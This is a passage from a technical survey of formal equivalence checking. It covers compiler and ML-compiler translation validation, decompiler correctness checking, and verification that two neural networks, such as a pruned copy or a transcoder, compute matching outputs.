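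Jelvani and colleagues reduce this conflict by giving each loop its own bound. If their faulty loop sits inside another loop, a bound of three for both produces nine copies of the body, but one iteration of the outer loop and three of the inner one expose the bug with only three copies. Their program tries combinations of bounds at random and uses each result to rule out others. A proof for one combination also covers every combination in which no bound is larger, and after a timeout the program skips larger ones. For one function with three nested loops, the largest uniform bound they could verify was 10. With separate bounds, they could verify 15, 15 and 6 iterations, or 15, 2 and 15. A uniform bound of 15 would have required 3,375 copies of the body. They report gains for 22 functions in a benchmark for vectorising compilers, but for only a few in SQLite and the audio encoder oggenc. They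 found none in gzip or bzip2, where most queries timed out regardless of the bounds.

### Disagreements about what the language means

Many of the bugs arose because LLVM's Language Reference was vague about points such as what "select" does with poison. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible interpretations of "select" and found that different parts of LLVM relied on different ones. Each optimisation could be correct under its own interpretation, but together they miscompiled real programs. The developers had to agree on a meaning before they could decide which optimisations to fix.

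Pointer comparison caused a similar dispute. Lopes and Regehr describe two reasonable rules for comparing the addresses of unrelated objects. One gives a definite answer and the other an arbitrary one. Each rule permits useful optimisations that the other forbids, and LLVM was performing both kinds.

Alive2 sometimes gave an instruction the wrong meaning. Its developers reported that several optimisations of an instruction that rearranges vectors were incorrect, but after a discussion the LLVM community settled on a rule that made them correct. Lopes and colleagues ask only that LLVM follow a consistent semantics, which need not be theirs.

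A bad definition can also make proofs too easy. In *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues found this problem with malloc, the C function that reserves memory. It returns a null pointer if it fails, and many programs never check for that. Under the obvious semantics, such a program has at least one execution with undefined behaviour, so a validator could accept almost any change to it as a valid optimisation. They therefore gave malloc a different semantics. With their memory encoding, Alive2 found 21 further bugs.

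### Validating compiled networks

Compilers for neural networks merge operations, rearrange arrays in memory and change the order of arithmetic. A mistake may only make the predictions slightly worse, which is hard to notice. *SMT-Based Translation Validation for Machine Learning Compiler* (Bang, Nam and colleagues, 2022) describes mlir-tv, a validator for MLIR, a compiler framework that TensorFlow uses. The validator works much like Alive2 but has to handle far more floating-point arithmetic.

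Solvers usually handle floating-point addition by simulating the hardware bit by bit, which produces very large formulas. mlir-tv instead treats addition as an unknown function with a few known properties, such as add(x, y) = add(y, x). If two programs agree for every function with these properties, they also agree for real floating-point addition. This abstraction lets mlir-tv represent each number with few bits. For example, comparing x + y with y + x involves at most four different numbers, which two bits are enough in principle to tell apart. On the mlir-tv team's own test pairs, the abstract encoding was on average 13.6 times faster than the exact one.

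Reordering a longer sum is a harder problem because it really can change the result. In double precision, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 equals 1, but 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) equals 0, because rounding swallows the 1. Programmers often accept such differences in exchange for speed, and a validator that insisted on exact results would reject their optimisations. mlir-tv can therefore assume that a sum depends only on which numbers it contains. To check that two lists contain the same numbers, it assigns an arbitrary code h(x) to each number x and compares the totals:

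Σ h(x) over list A = Σ h(x) over list B, for every possible h

If h is 1 for one particular number and 0 for all others, each total counts how often that number occurs in its list. The totals therefore agree for every h only if the lists are rearrangements of each other. A proof that uses this assumption applies to idealised addition and does not bound the difference between the rounded results.

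On MLIR's own tests, mlir-tv validated 433 of 2,467 function pairs, failed on 8 and timed out on 8. It supports only about 100 operations, which presumably accounts for most of the remaining pairs. Among the errors it exposed was a rule that replaced x + 0 with x, which is wrong when x is negative zero because the floating-point sum (−0) + (+0) is +0. mlir-tv also checked the compilation of three small trained networks, which were first split into functions of about ten instructions each. Every step passed for a text classifier, but the last two steps failed for two image models because of unsupported operations.

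Later tools scale to large language models by working with whole matrix operations. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, check the plans that divide the training of a model among thousands of processors. A typical mistake is to leave out the step that adds up partial results from different processors. Training then continues without any error message and may waste weeks of computation. TrainVerify proves that for every input, the divided computation gives the same result as the undivided one. Three techniques make this feasible:

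- It cuts the computation into stages and proves each one separately. If the outputs of one stage are equal, the next stage can take equal inputs for granted.
- The training framework records which pieces of each array belong to which original array, so the verifier doesn't have to guess.
- It does the proofs on much smaller arrays, and a general argument extends the results to full size.

It has verified the training plans for Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion), taking up to half a day. The proof treats all values as exact real numbers and doesn't cover the software and hardware that carry out the plan. *Axon* (2026) describes an optimiser that checks its own rewrites of matrix programs with an SMT solver. The optimiser relies on laws such as distributivity, which also hold exactly only for real numbers.

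Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, compare two separately written implementations of the same model, one from Hugging Face's Transformers library and one from vLLM, a system for running models quickly. Their tool, Emerge, runs both on the same input and looks for intermediate results that match to within about 1%. A match is only a hint. Emerge then looks for a general rule that would explain it, for example

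linear(a, transpose(c), b) = addmm(b, a, c)

which relates two ways of multiplying by a weight matrix and adding a constant. It proves simple rules with an SMT solver and tests the others on random inputs. Among the rules it only tests are those for attention, which vLLM computes in a single opaque operation. A verdict of "equivalent" is therefore only as strong as the weakest rule behind it.

Emerge took between 11 seconds and 6 minutes to match correct implementations from five model families. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new problems, including a GPT-2 setting for scaling attention that both libraries silently ignored in some configurations. Two of the three bugs it missed were in branches that the chosen inputs never reached.

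### Exact and approximate copies in aviation

Aircraft manufacturers face the same issue when they move a trained network from the training software to an onboard computer. A European and American working group is drafting a standard for this, known as ED-324 or ARP 6983. According to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), its aim is for the onboard computer to reproduce the trained model's behaviour exactly.

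In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues distinguish four levels of description to clarify what "exactly" should mean. The first level gives only the mathematical formulas. The second adds the number formats, the third adds the order of every operation, and the fourth adds the processor's registers and rounding. Engineers can expect identical bits only at the fourth level.

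Their alternative is to derive a permitted error from the model's safety requirements. Let f be the true value, f₁ the trained model and f₂ the onboard copy. If the requirement is that the average absolute error must not exceed R, then

average |f − f₂| ≤ average |f − f₁| + max |f₁ − f₂|

so the copy meets the requirement if the last term is at most R minus the trained model's own average error. One of their models estimates the weight of a helicopter. Its average error is 0.053 and the limit is 0.07, which leaves 0.017 for the copy. They repeat the calculation for seven other measures and use the strictest result, 0.008.

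With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the copy on the embedded processor met the requirement, differing from the original by at most 7 × 10⁻⁷. A version with standard 16-bit floating-point numbers also passed, with a largest difference of 0.003. A version with bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, differed by up to 0.02 and failed. Valot and colleagues measured these differences on 4,288 test samples, so the results do not bound the difference on other inputs.

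### Why a compiled copy is easier to check than a learned one

A correctly compiled network computes the same function as the original, apart from rounding, whatever the values of its weights. For example, the rule that Emerge found for linear and addmm holds for every matrix c. A verifier can therefore treat billions of weights as unknown symbols, and the length of the proof depends mainly on the number of operations. This is also why TrainVerify can work with small arrays.

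No such rule connects a transcoder to the MLP layer it approximates. Whether they differ by at most δ depends on the parameter values of both, so a verifier has to compute with all of them over an entire input region. It can't shrink the matrices first, because a smaller transcoder would be a different function with different errors.

An MLP layer has no loops to unroll, but the input region would limit the check in the same way that the unrolling bound does in Alive2. An accepted transcoder could still be badly wrong outside that region.

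The aviation criterion carries over more directly. The inequality does not require f₁ and f₂ to share weights, so it would also apply to a network and its replacement model. Researchers could start from a conclusion they want to draw about the original, work out how much error it tolerates, and use that as δ. For a guarantee, they would need to prove a bound on max |f₁ − f₂| over the whole region.

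## Comparing decompiled code with the binary by symbolic execution

A decompiler reverses a compiler's work by translating a binary, which is a program in machine code, into readable source code, usually C. Security analysts use decompilers to examine malware and other software whose source code they don't have. Like researchers who study a replacement model, they want to know what the original does. The decompiled code therefore has to match the binary, whereas in compilation the machine code has to match the source. Decompiled code that reads well but behaves differently from the binary would mislead them.

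Compilation discards variable names, most type information and the structure of loops and conditions. A decompiler has to infer them using heuristic rules, many of which exist mainly to make the output easier to read. Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, has 151 such rules, and angr, another open-source tool, has 41. *D-Helix* (Zou, Khan and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 15 decompilers and found that only three included methods for preserving meaning. As with transcoders, making the output more readable makes it less accurate. But decompiled code can match its binary exactly, so it makes sense to ask whether the two are equivalent and expect a yes or no.

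### From a binary to a question for a solver

D-Helix tests a decompiler one function at a time. The first stage of a decompiler, the *lifter*, turns machine code into an intermediate representation (IR), and the later stages turn the IR into C. D-Helix compiles the C back into an IR and compares that IR with the lifter's.

The first obstacle is that decompiled code often isn't valid C. D-Helix puts each function in a separate file and uses the compiler's error messages to repair it. If a variable is undefined, D-Helix declares it with the type and initial value found in the lifted IR, or with defaults if it finds none. If the compiler reports a type mismatch, D-Helix substitutes the expected type. It abandons a function after ten unsuccessful rounds. The repairs can introduce errors, which D-Helix may then attribute to the decompiler.

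Next, D-Helix executes both versions symbolically and records each return value as a formula over the arguments. Zou and colleagues call this formula a *symbolic model*. In one of their examples, a function returns 1 if its 8-bit argument a is 7 or 15, and 0 otherwise:

if a = 7 then 1 else (if a = 15 then 1 else 0)

Another function computes a & 0xf7, which sets the bit worth 8 to zero, and returns 1 if the result is 7:

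if (a & 0xf7) = 7 then 1 else 0

D-Helix uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether any value of a makes the two formulas give different results. In binary, 7 is 00000111 and 15 is 00001111. They differ only in the fourth bit from the right, so they are the only two numbers that become 7 when that bit is set to zero. Z3 therefore finds no such value, and D-Helix treats the functions as equivalent even though they have different branches and share hardly any code.

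If Z3 finds a difference, D-Helix looks for the cause by switching some of the decompiler's rules on or off, decompiling the function again and repeating the comparison. Ghidra's 151 rules allow 2¹⁵¹ combinations, so D-Helix changes one rule at a time, then two, beginning with combinations that corrected earlier functions. Trying those combinations first reduced the search for one function from more than 15 days to about three hours.

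### A comparison with the wrong sign

One of the bugs that D-Helix exposed in Ghidra turned 128 into −128. In this simplified version, c is a signed 8-bit character:

```
original            decompiled
if (c < 128)        if (c < -128)
    return 1;           return 1;
return 0;           return 0;
```

The machine code compares 32-bit numbers, and in 32 bits 128 is an ordinary positive number. Ghidra gets from there to −128 in three steps:

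1. The lifted code contains the opposite test, 128 <= c. One rule rewrites it as 127 < c, which is equivalent for whole numbers.
2. Because 127 fits into a signed 8-bit number, a second rule shortens the constant from 32 bits to 8. This is still correct, since c has only 8 bits of its own.
3. To make the code more readable, Ghidra reverses the test, so that 127 < c becomes c < 128. The largest signed 8-bit number is 127, though. The bit pattern for 128 is 10000000, and in a signed 8-bit number the leading 1 makes this −128.

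To find a distinguishing input, the solver needs a value of c for which

(if c < 128 then 1 else 0) ≠ (if c < −128 then 1 else 0)

A signed 8-bit number lies between −128 and 127. The original always returns 1 because every such number is less than 128, while the decompiled version always returns 0 because none is less than −128. All 256 possible values are therefore counterexamples, and the solver might return c = 65, for example. D-Helix also found that disabling either of the first two rules removes the error.

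A single test would have caught this mistake, but others are very hard to find by random testing. *Revisiting Re-executability* (Hu, Wang and Leach, 2026) describes a function that checks whether a requested piece of memory lies inside a buffer. The decompiled version adds the offset and the length as 32-bit numbers and compares the sum with the size of the buffer. If the buffer has 64 bytes, an offset of 16 and a length of 4,294,967,280 add up to 2³², which wraps around to 0, so the decompiled version accepts a request for about four gigabytes. About one in 66 million random pairs of offset and length would reveal the problem. A solver can find such a pair directly because the formula includes the overflow.

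### Results for Ghidra and angr

Zou and colleagues ran D-Helix on 2,004 binaries and object files from eight open-source projects, including FFmpeg, curl and OpenSSL. The two decompilers produced about 93,000 functions from them:

| Functions | Ghidra | angr |
|---|---|---|
| Decompiled | about 55,400 | about 37,600 |
| Valid C without repairs | 13,780 (24.9%) | 10,953 (29.1%) |
| Valid C after repairs | 40,129 (72.4%) | 16,910 (45.0%) |
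| Compared successfully | 36,628 | 15,877 |
| Found wrong | 443 | 4,071 |

The paper reports 4,515 wrong functions in total, one more than the sum of its separate counts. D-Helix flagged errors in about 1% of the Ghidra functions it compared and 26% of the angr functions. In a random sample of 500 of the flagged angr functions, 30% had no instructions.

D-Helix reached no verdict on about a third of the functions decompiled by Ghidra and more than half of those decompiled by angr, mostly because the decompiled code didn't compile. Of the functions that compiled but could not be compared, more than half failed because of errors in the underlying tools, and only about 10% because the solver ran out of time. About a third contained unsupported instructions, such as the floating-point arithmetic that neural networks depend on.

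The wrong functions revealed 25 distinct bugs, eight known and 17 new. Developers had fixed ten of the new ones by the time of publication. Changing Ghidra's rules corrected 72 of its 443 wrong functions. Those 72 came from seven bugs, which the paper counts as fixed automatically, but D-Helix only avoids the faulty rules, and someone still has to repair them. Changing angr's existing rules corrected none of its wrong functions, because its errors lay elsewhere in the code.

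The team checked D-Helix's verdicts by hand on 200 functions per decompiler. They report an average F1 score of about 97%, which reflects both false alarms and missed errors. One false alarm came from a function that returns the pointer it receives. The two symbolic execution engines had placed the pointer at different addresses, so the return values looked different. All the missed errors occurred because D-Helix relies on the decompiler to determine which arguments a function takes. If the binary calls f(a) and the decompiled code calls f(), D-Helix omits the argument from both models and finds no difference.

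### What counts as equivalent

D-Helix compares only return values. If a function erases a password from memory and returns 0, a decompiled version that only returns 0 would pass. D-Helix also treats global variables as constants, so it misses errors that depend on how they change.

It also assumes that the lifted IR is correct. If the lifter mistranslates an instruction, the decompiled code will contain the same error and the comparison will still succeed.

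D-Helix checks functions one at a time, so when one function calls another, it doesn't have the called function's code. Instead, it models the call as returning the sum of the lowest bytes of its arguments. This result depends on the arguments, so the comparison can expose some errors. But a sum is the same in any order, so D-Helix can miss swapped arguments. It also can't distinguish calls to two different functions with the same arguments.

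*Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) uses a broader definition of equivalence to check decompilers based on language models. Two functions must return the same values and leave the same values in global variables and in any memory reachable through their pointers. They must also make matching calls to other functions, with the same arguments and under the same conditions. The order of the calls doesn't matter, so Faultless treats a function that prints "a" and then "b" as equivalent to one that prints "b" and then "a". Without the code of the called functions, it can't determine which calls affect one another, and requiring the original order would make it reject many correct translations.

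### Path explosion

Symbolic execution splits in two whenever it reaches a branch whose condition depends on an unknown input. A function with 20 independent branches in a row has 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. If the input determines how many times a loop runs, the number of paths may be unlimited. This growth, called *path explosion*, is the main obstacle to using symbolic execution on large programs.

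D-Helix explores a function for two minutes by default. If that isn't enough, it cuts off every path that would execute the same branch more than twice. It then misses errors that appear only in later iterations, as Alive2 does. Zou and colleagues left out binaries larger than 30 MiB because one 100 MiB FFmpeg binary took 14 days.

Faultless avoids much of the growth by merging paths. When two branches meet again, it combines their results into one state in which some values are if-then-else formulas. It so executes each piece of code only once, however many paths lead to it, but the formulas become larger. For loops, it compares one arbitrary iteration of each version, much as Necula's validator does. This works only if each loop in one version has a counterpart in the other. On a dataset of realistic functions, 90% of the checks took less than a second.

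The same difficulty arises with neural networks, because each ReLU unit is also a branch. A layer with 1,000 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, too many to examine one by one.

### Running the decompiled function inside the real program

*DecompileBench* (Gao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) argues that symbolic methods fail on real software because of path explosion, and that unit tests are insufficient because they usually check a function's results but not its effects on memory and global state. The benchmark therefore puts each decompiled function back into the original program and runs the whole program.

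Their 23,400 functions come from 130 projects in OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously tests open-source software on generated inputs. They run each program on a stored set of inputs, first with the original function and then with the decompiled one. The decompiled function passes if every condition in the program evaluates to true, and to false, the same number of times in both cases.

The commercial decompiler Hex-Rays did best, with an average of 58% of its functions compiling and 42% passing. The pass rate was 52% for programs compiled without optimisation and 36% at the highest optimisation level. When Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to improve Hex-Rays' output, the pass rate fell to 35%. MLM, a model specialised in decompilation, had a pass rate of only 20%, but another language model rated its code far more readable than Hex-Rays' output.

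The test can detect effects that D-Helix ignores, but it covers only the stored inputs and compares branches rather than values. A function that returns a slightly wrong number will pass if no branch depends on the difference.

The claim that symbolic methods fail on real code is also too broad. Hu and colleagues tried them on 120 functions, half of them from DecompileBench, compiled for two types of processor at four optimisation levels, for a total of 960 tasks. In their system, SymDec, a language model revises Ghidra's output until it compiles and passes ten tests. SymDec then searches symbolically for an input on which the return values or the contents of output buffers differ. Before reporting a difference, it runs both binaries on that input, which eliminates false alarms like the one with the pointer.

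The outcomes for the two halves were as follows, as shares of all tasks:

| Result of the symbolic comparison | DecompileBench | ExeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no difference found | 50.2% | 62.7% |
| Incomplete, no difference found | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Timed out | 28.1% | 14.4% |
| Difference confirmed | 0.5% | 1.3% |

The remaining tasks failed the tests or ended in another error. Path explosion is a serious problem, but about half of the functions from the critics' own benchmark could be compared completely. These functions are probably easier than average, since Hu and colleagues kept only those that compiled for both processors and could be tested. Even a completed comparison covers only buffers up to a fixed size.

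SymDec proved that 4.5% of the first candidates to pass all ten tests were wrong, while random testing found errors in 2.4% of them.

### Verified decompilation

Another option is to prove the decompiler itself correct, as Leroy did with CompCert. Verbeek, Olivier and Ravindran (2020), in *Sound C Code Decompilation for a subset of x86-64 Binaries*, describe FoxDec, which does this for several of its stages. They used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant similar to Coq, to prove that their method of recovering loops and conditions preserves every path through the program. FoxDec then summarises each block of instructions symbolically. The summary is correct if, for every block b and every state σ of the machine,

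exec(b, σ) = eval(symb(b), σ)

The left side is the state after running the instructions, and the right side is the state given by the summary. In the team's example, the binary shifts a number left by one bit and then multiplies it by 3, which FoxDec summarises as a multiplication by 6. The team proved each simplification rule behind such summaries. In another stage, Z3 determines which memory accesses overlap and so belong to the same variable.

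FoxDec declares each variable in a form that allows a signed, unsigned or floating-point number, and the C code selects one at each use. This avoids guessing the variable's type, which can't always be inferred. Verbeek and colleagues concede that inferred types would make the code much easier to read.

The price in coverage is higher. FoxDec excludes binaries with any of the following:

- indirect branches, which are jumps to an address that the program computes as it runs
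- functions that take a variable number of arguments
- code that modifies itself
- setjmp and longjmp, which let a C program jump out of one function and back into another
- concurrency

Users also have to supply the functions' signatures. When FoxDec can't determine whether a number is an address, it adds a warning to the output, and the guarantee applies only to code without warnings. The team tested FoxDec on 61 functions from a mathematical library, with 100 million random inputs for each.

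*Verifiably Correct Lifting of Position-Independent x86-64 Binaries to Symbolized Assembly* (Verbeek, Naus and Ravindran, 2024) switches from verifying the decompiler to checking each result, and can handle indirect branches. The paper argues that this problem differs from translation validation for compilers. A compiler validator can look up the possible targets of a jump in the source code, but here they have to be worked out from the binary alone.

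Their tool turns a binary into assembly code with labels in place of fixed addresses, and an ordinary assembler turns that into a new binary. Isabelle/HOL then checks a proof that the old and new binaries run in lockstep. The proof pairs up the binaries' *basic blocks*, which are stretches of code without branches, and shows that the two blocks in each pair have the same effect once the addresses are adjusted. The proof can treat most operations as unknown functions, because it only has to show that both blocks apply the same operations to the same values.

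The method was applied to 16 binaries, including tar, wget and ssh. All the new versions behaved correctly in tests except ssh, which sometimes diverged from the original when it should have printed an error message. The method excludes C++ programs, programs that must be loaded at a fixed address, and programs whose behaviour depends on the numerical values of addresses. It also relies on Ghidra to find the blocks in both binaries. If Ghidra misses reachable code, the proof covers only part of the program.

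A lockstep proof is possible because labelled assembly is very close to machine code. LLVM IR is one step further away, and in 2024 Verbeek and colleagues considered it an open problem to validate lifted LLVM IR against a binary. A transcoder is even further from the layer it imitates, and the two have no matching steps to pair.

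## Equivalence checking between two neural networks

A verifier can compare two neural networks by their outputs even if their internal steps don't match. Most research on this compares a network with a compressed copy. Engineers delete some of a network's neurons (*pruning*) or round its weights to fewer bits (*quantization*) so that it fits on a small device, and they want a proof that the smaller network still behaves like the original. Most of the methods don't depend on how the second network was made, so in principle they also apply to a transcoder and its MLP layer.

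### Exact, δ- and top-1 equivalence

Let f and g be two networks with the same inputs and outputs, and let X be the input region. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) defines several kinds of equivalence. The strictest, *exact equivalence*, requires f(x) = g(x) for every x in X. The paper also covers the two looser kinds introduced earlier. *δ-equivalence* requires |fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x)| ≤ δ for every output i, and *top-1 equivalence* requires only that f and g have the same highest-scoring output.

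Exact equivalence is usually too strict a requirement for a compressed network. Which of the other two criteria is appropriate depends on whether the user needs the network's scores or only its choice.

Suppose f gives the scores 0.51 and 0.49 on every input in the region. A network that gives 0.49 and 0.51 is δ-equivalent to f for δ = 0.02 but makes the opposite choice. A network that gives 5 and 1 always makes the same choice as f, although its first score differs by 4.49. So neither property implies the other. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, found disagreements of this kind among pruned classifiers of handwritten digits. δ-equivalence guarantees the same choice wherever f's highest score exceeds all the others by more than 2δ, because each score can differ by at most δ between the two networks.

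Exact and top-1 equivalence are transitive, so if f is equivalent to g and g is equivalent to h, then f is equivalent to h. For δ-equivalence, the tolerances add up, so f and h may differ by up to 2δ. The guarantee therefore weakens with each network added to a chain, unlike in CompCert's chain of exact passes.

### What the complexity results mean

For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is *NP-complete*. This means a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, and a fast method for finding one would also lead to fast methods for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) proved this for δ-equivalence in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*.

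Their proof builds on an earlier result that it is NP-complete to decide whether a single network N has an input in the region for which its output satisfies some linear constraints. They use N as the first network and construct the second from N and the constraints so that the two outputs differ by at least δ exactly when N's output satisfies the constraints. A fast equivalence checker would therefore solve the single-network problem too. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues proved the corresponding result for top-1 equivalence. Proving that no counterexample exists is the complementary problem, so proving either kind of equivalence is *coNP-complete*.

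Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every pair of ReLU networks. But a verifier can be sound and fast if it sometimes returns "unknown", and a complete verifier can be fast on the pairs that people want to compare. The 2021 paper splits the input region into pieces on which both networks are linear. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of ReLU units, but in practice it is usually far smaller.

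A counterexample to equivalence is quick to check, but there may be no quick way to confirm that two networks are equivalent. Unless NP = coNP, which is also unlikely, some equivalent pairs have no short proof in any proof system, so even if training supplied hints for the checker, they could not make every check fast.

### Encoding both networks for a solver

The most direct method is to turn the whole question into a formula. Eleftheriadis and colleagues do this for the SMT solver Z3. Each weighted sum becomes a linear equation, and a ReLU unit with input z and output h becomes

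(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0)

The formula encodes both networks with the same input and requires their outputs to violate the chosen equivalence, so any solution is a counterexample.

As a sanity check, they compared networks with identical copies of themselves. Z3 confirmed equivalence for a digit classifier with 5.6 million parameters in about 25 minutes. They then changed one weight in the copy of a much smaller classifier, with 7,960 parameters. Z3 still took only 30 seconds to prove that no score differed by more than 10, a very loose tolerance, but it could not settle top-1 equivalence within the ten-minute limit. After they changed a second weight, all their checks timed out. Identical copies are presumably easy because the solver can simplify two matching formulas without reasoning about individual ReLU units, so the 5.6-million-parameter result is weak evidence of the size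 of networks that Z3 can handle.

Finding differences was much easier. For five pairs of digit classifiers with different architectures, Z3 found counterexamples for 19 of 20 properties, each within about two minutes, and ran out of memory on the other.

*Mixed-integer programming* replaces the "or" in the formula with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, the constraints are

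h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

The constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. An optimiser can then maximise the difference between the two outputs, which gives the smallest valid δ rather than just a yes or no. MILPEquiv, a tool from 2020, works this way and allows the two networks to have different structures, but Teuber and colleagues say it has succeeded only on small cases, such as a pair of digit classifiers with 64 input pixels and 84 ReLU units in total.

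### Enclosures and splitting

Most verifiers that scale further compute an *enclosure*, a set that is certain to contain every output the network can produce on the region. Take these two networks on the interval from −1 to 1:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

g(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.9 · ReLU(−x − 0.1)

g resembles a slightly damaged copy of f, with one weight and one offset changed. For positive x they are equal. From −0.1 to 0 the difference f − g is −x, and below −0.1 it is 0.09 − 0.1x. The largest difference is therefore 0.19, at x = −1.

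The simplest enclosure is an interval for each neuron. Both ReLU terms in f lie between 0 and 1, so f lies between 0 and 2. Similarly, g lies between 0 and 1.81. Subtracting these ranges shows only that the networks differ by at most 2. This bound is sound but more than ten times too large. One reason is that both networks contain ReLU(x), and the calculation allows it to be 1 in f while it is 0 in g. If the verifier cancels the shared term first, the bound falls to 1. The other two terms still cause the same problem, since an interval does not record that both depend on the same x.

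A *zonotope* keeps some of that information. It represents each neuron's value as

c + g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + … + gₙsₙ

where c and the gᵢ are fixed numbers and each sᵢ may be anything from −1 to 1. Neurons that depend on the same input share the same sᵢ, so their common parts can cancel. Multiplying by a weight matrix is exact. A ReLU unit is exact too if its input is always positive or always negative. If the input z can have either sign, the unit is *unstable*, and the zonotope has to cover the bend in the function. With z between l and u and λ = u/(u − l), it uses the fact that

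λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λz − λl

and adds a new sᵢ for the gap between the two lines.

In the example, ReLU(x) lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, and ReLU(−x) lies between −0.5x and −0.5x + 0.5. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels and f lies between 0 and 1, its true range. But subtracting a separate zonotope for g gives a bound of about 1.14 on the difference, because each network's unstable units add their own independent errors.

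To get a tighter bound, the verifier can split the region into pieces and bound each piece separately. Splitting at −0.1 and 0 settles the sign of every ReLU input:

| Piece | f(x) | g(x) | f(x) − g(x) | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.1 | −x | −0.9x − 0.09 | 0.09 − 0.1x | 0.19 |
| −0.1 to 0 | −x | 0 | −x | 0.1 |
| 0 to 1 | x | x | 0 | 0 |

This recovers the exact answer if the verifier subtracts the linear expressions before substituting numbers. Plain interval arithmetic would still give a bound of 1 on the first piece, because −x can be 1 and g can be 0 there, though not at the same x.

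Geometric path enumeration, the method in the 2021 paper, finds such pieces automatically. It passes the region through f and splits it wherever a ReLU input changes sign, here at 0. It then passes each piece through g, which adds the split at −0.1. Since every final piece keeps the constraints from both networks, the verifier can compare the two outputs input by input. Like MILPEquiv, it accepts networks with different structures, and it was faster on four of the five δ-equivalence benchmarks. But it needed considerable tuning, and an early version took about 15 hours for nine test cases.

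Near-identical networks are hard for this approach to handle because their ReLU units change sign at almost the same places, which doubles the number of splits and creates very thin pieces, like the one from −0.1 to 0. Ordinary solvers make rounding errors on pieces this thin, so Teuber and colleagues use an exact solver to confirm that a piece is empty before discarding it. They recommend other methods for copies with slightly rounded weights.

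### Tracking the difference

*Differential verification* uses the similarity between the two networks. It pairs each neuron in one network with the neuron at the same position in the other and bounds the difference between their values, layer by layer.

In the example, the inputs to the two neurons that don't match exactly are −x and −x − 0.1, which always differ by 0.1. ReLU never widens a gap. If u and v are the two neurons' outputs, then u − v lies between 0 and 0.1. The networks multiply them by 1 and 0.9, so the final difference is

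u − 0.9v = (u − v) + 0.1v ≤ 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19

because v is at most 0.9. This is the exact answer without any splitting. The same calculation works for a whole layer. If y₁ and y₂ are the values that enter the layer in the two networks, W₁ and W₂ the weight matrices, and b₁ and b₂ the offsets, then

(W₁y₁ + b₁) − (W₂y₂ + b₂) = W₁(y₁ − y₂) + (W₁ − W₂)y₂ + (b₁ − b₂)

The first term on the right carries forward the difference from earlier layers. The other two come from the changes in this layer. If the weights have barely changed, all three terms are small, even when the values themselves vary widely.

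ReluDiff introduced this idea in 2020, and NeuroDiff refined it the same year. According to *SimCert* (2026), they differ mainly at the ReLU units, where ReluDiff switches to fixed numerical ranges and NeuroDiff uses more precise linear bounds. VeryDiff, which Teuber and colleagues built in 2024, computes one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference. Each neuron in a pair can be always positive, always negative or unstable, which makes nine combinations. In six of them, VeryDiff can write the new difference as a linear expression in the zonotopes it already has. The other three require an extra error term. If the final bound is too loose, VeryDiff halves the input region and repeats the analysis.

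*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates the benefit with two copies of a small network. The difference zonotope stays at exactly zero, whereas separate zonotopes build up errors and can't be used to prove that the copies are equal.

The same idea can guide the splitting. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split on the sign of the difference between two paired neurons instead of the sign of a single neuron's input. On 817 problems, this solved more cases in less time than splitting on single neurons. Their problems compare one network's outputs on two nearby inputs, so the weights on both sides are identical. It is not yet known how well the technique works for two different networks.

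### What VeryDiff has proved

Teuber and colleagues mainly compare their method with α,β-CROWN, a verifier for single networks. To use it for equivalence, they construct a *difference network*, which runs both networks on the same input and subtracts one output from the other. They tested pruned networks for aircraft collision avoidance, digit recognition, and the classification of particle jets (sprays of particles from collisions at CERN).

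| Networks | ReLU units in each | Property | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN | VeryDiff's median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 250 | δ-equivalence, δ = 0.05 | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| Digits | 200 | δ-equivalence, δ = 1 | 352 | 175 | 517 |
| Particle jets | 40 to 160 | Top-1 equivalence where the original is confident | 77 | 18 | 325 |

The speedups cover only cases that both tools solved. Teuber and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN on a single processor core, but its developers designed it for graphics processors, so the gap would probably be smaller on those. They warn that their configuration of α,β-CROWN may have exaggerated the speedup for digits. VeryDiff is clearly ahead in the number of proofs, which is better evidence than the speedups, although α,β-CROWN was better at finding counterexamples.

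VeryDiff found counterexamples to equivalence for 1,427 of the 1,600 questions about the particle-jet networks, so no tool could have proved equivalence for more than the remaining 173.

To find out how much of the improvement comes from tracking differences, the team also ran VeryDiff without the third zonotope. The number of δ-equivalence proofs dropped from 352 to 23 on the digit networks but only from 150 to 149 on the collision-avoidance networks, where the simpler version was usually faster. The collision-avoidance networks have only 5 inputs, against 784 for the digit networks, so splitting the region takes much less computation. When the team pruned up to 51% of the digit networks' weights and retrained the networks to recover their accuracy, VeryDiff still proved more cases with the third zonotope (484) than without it (106).

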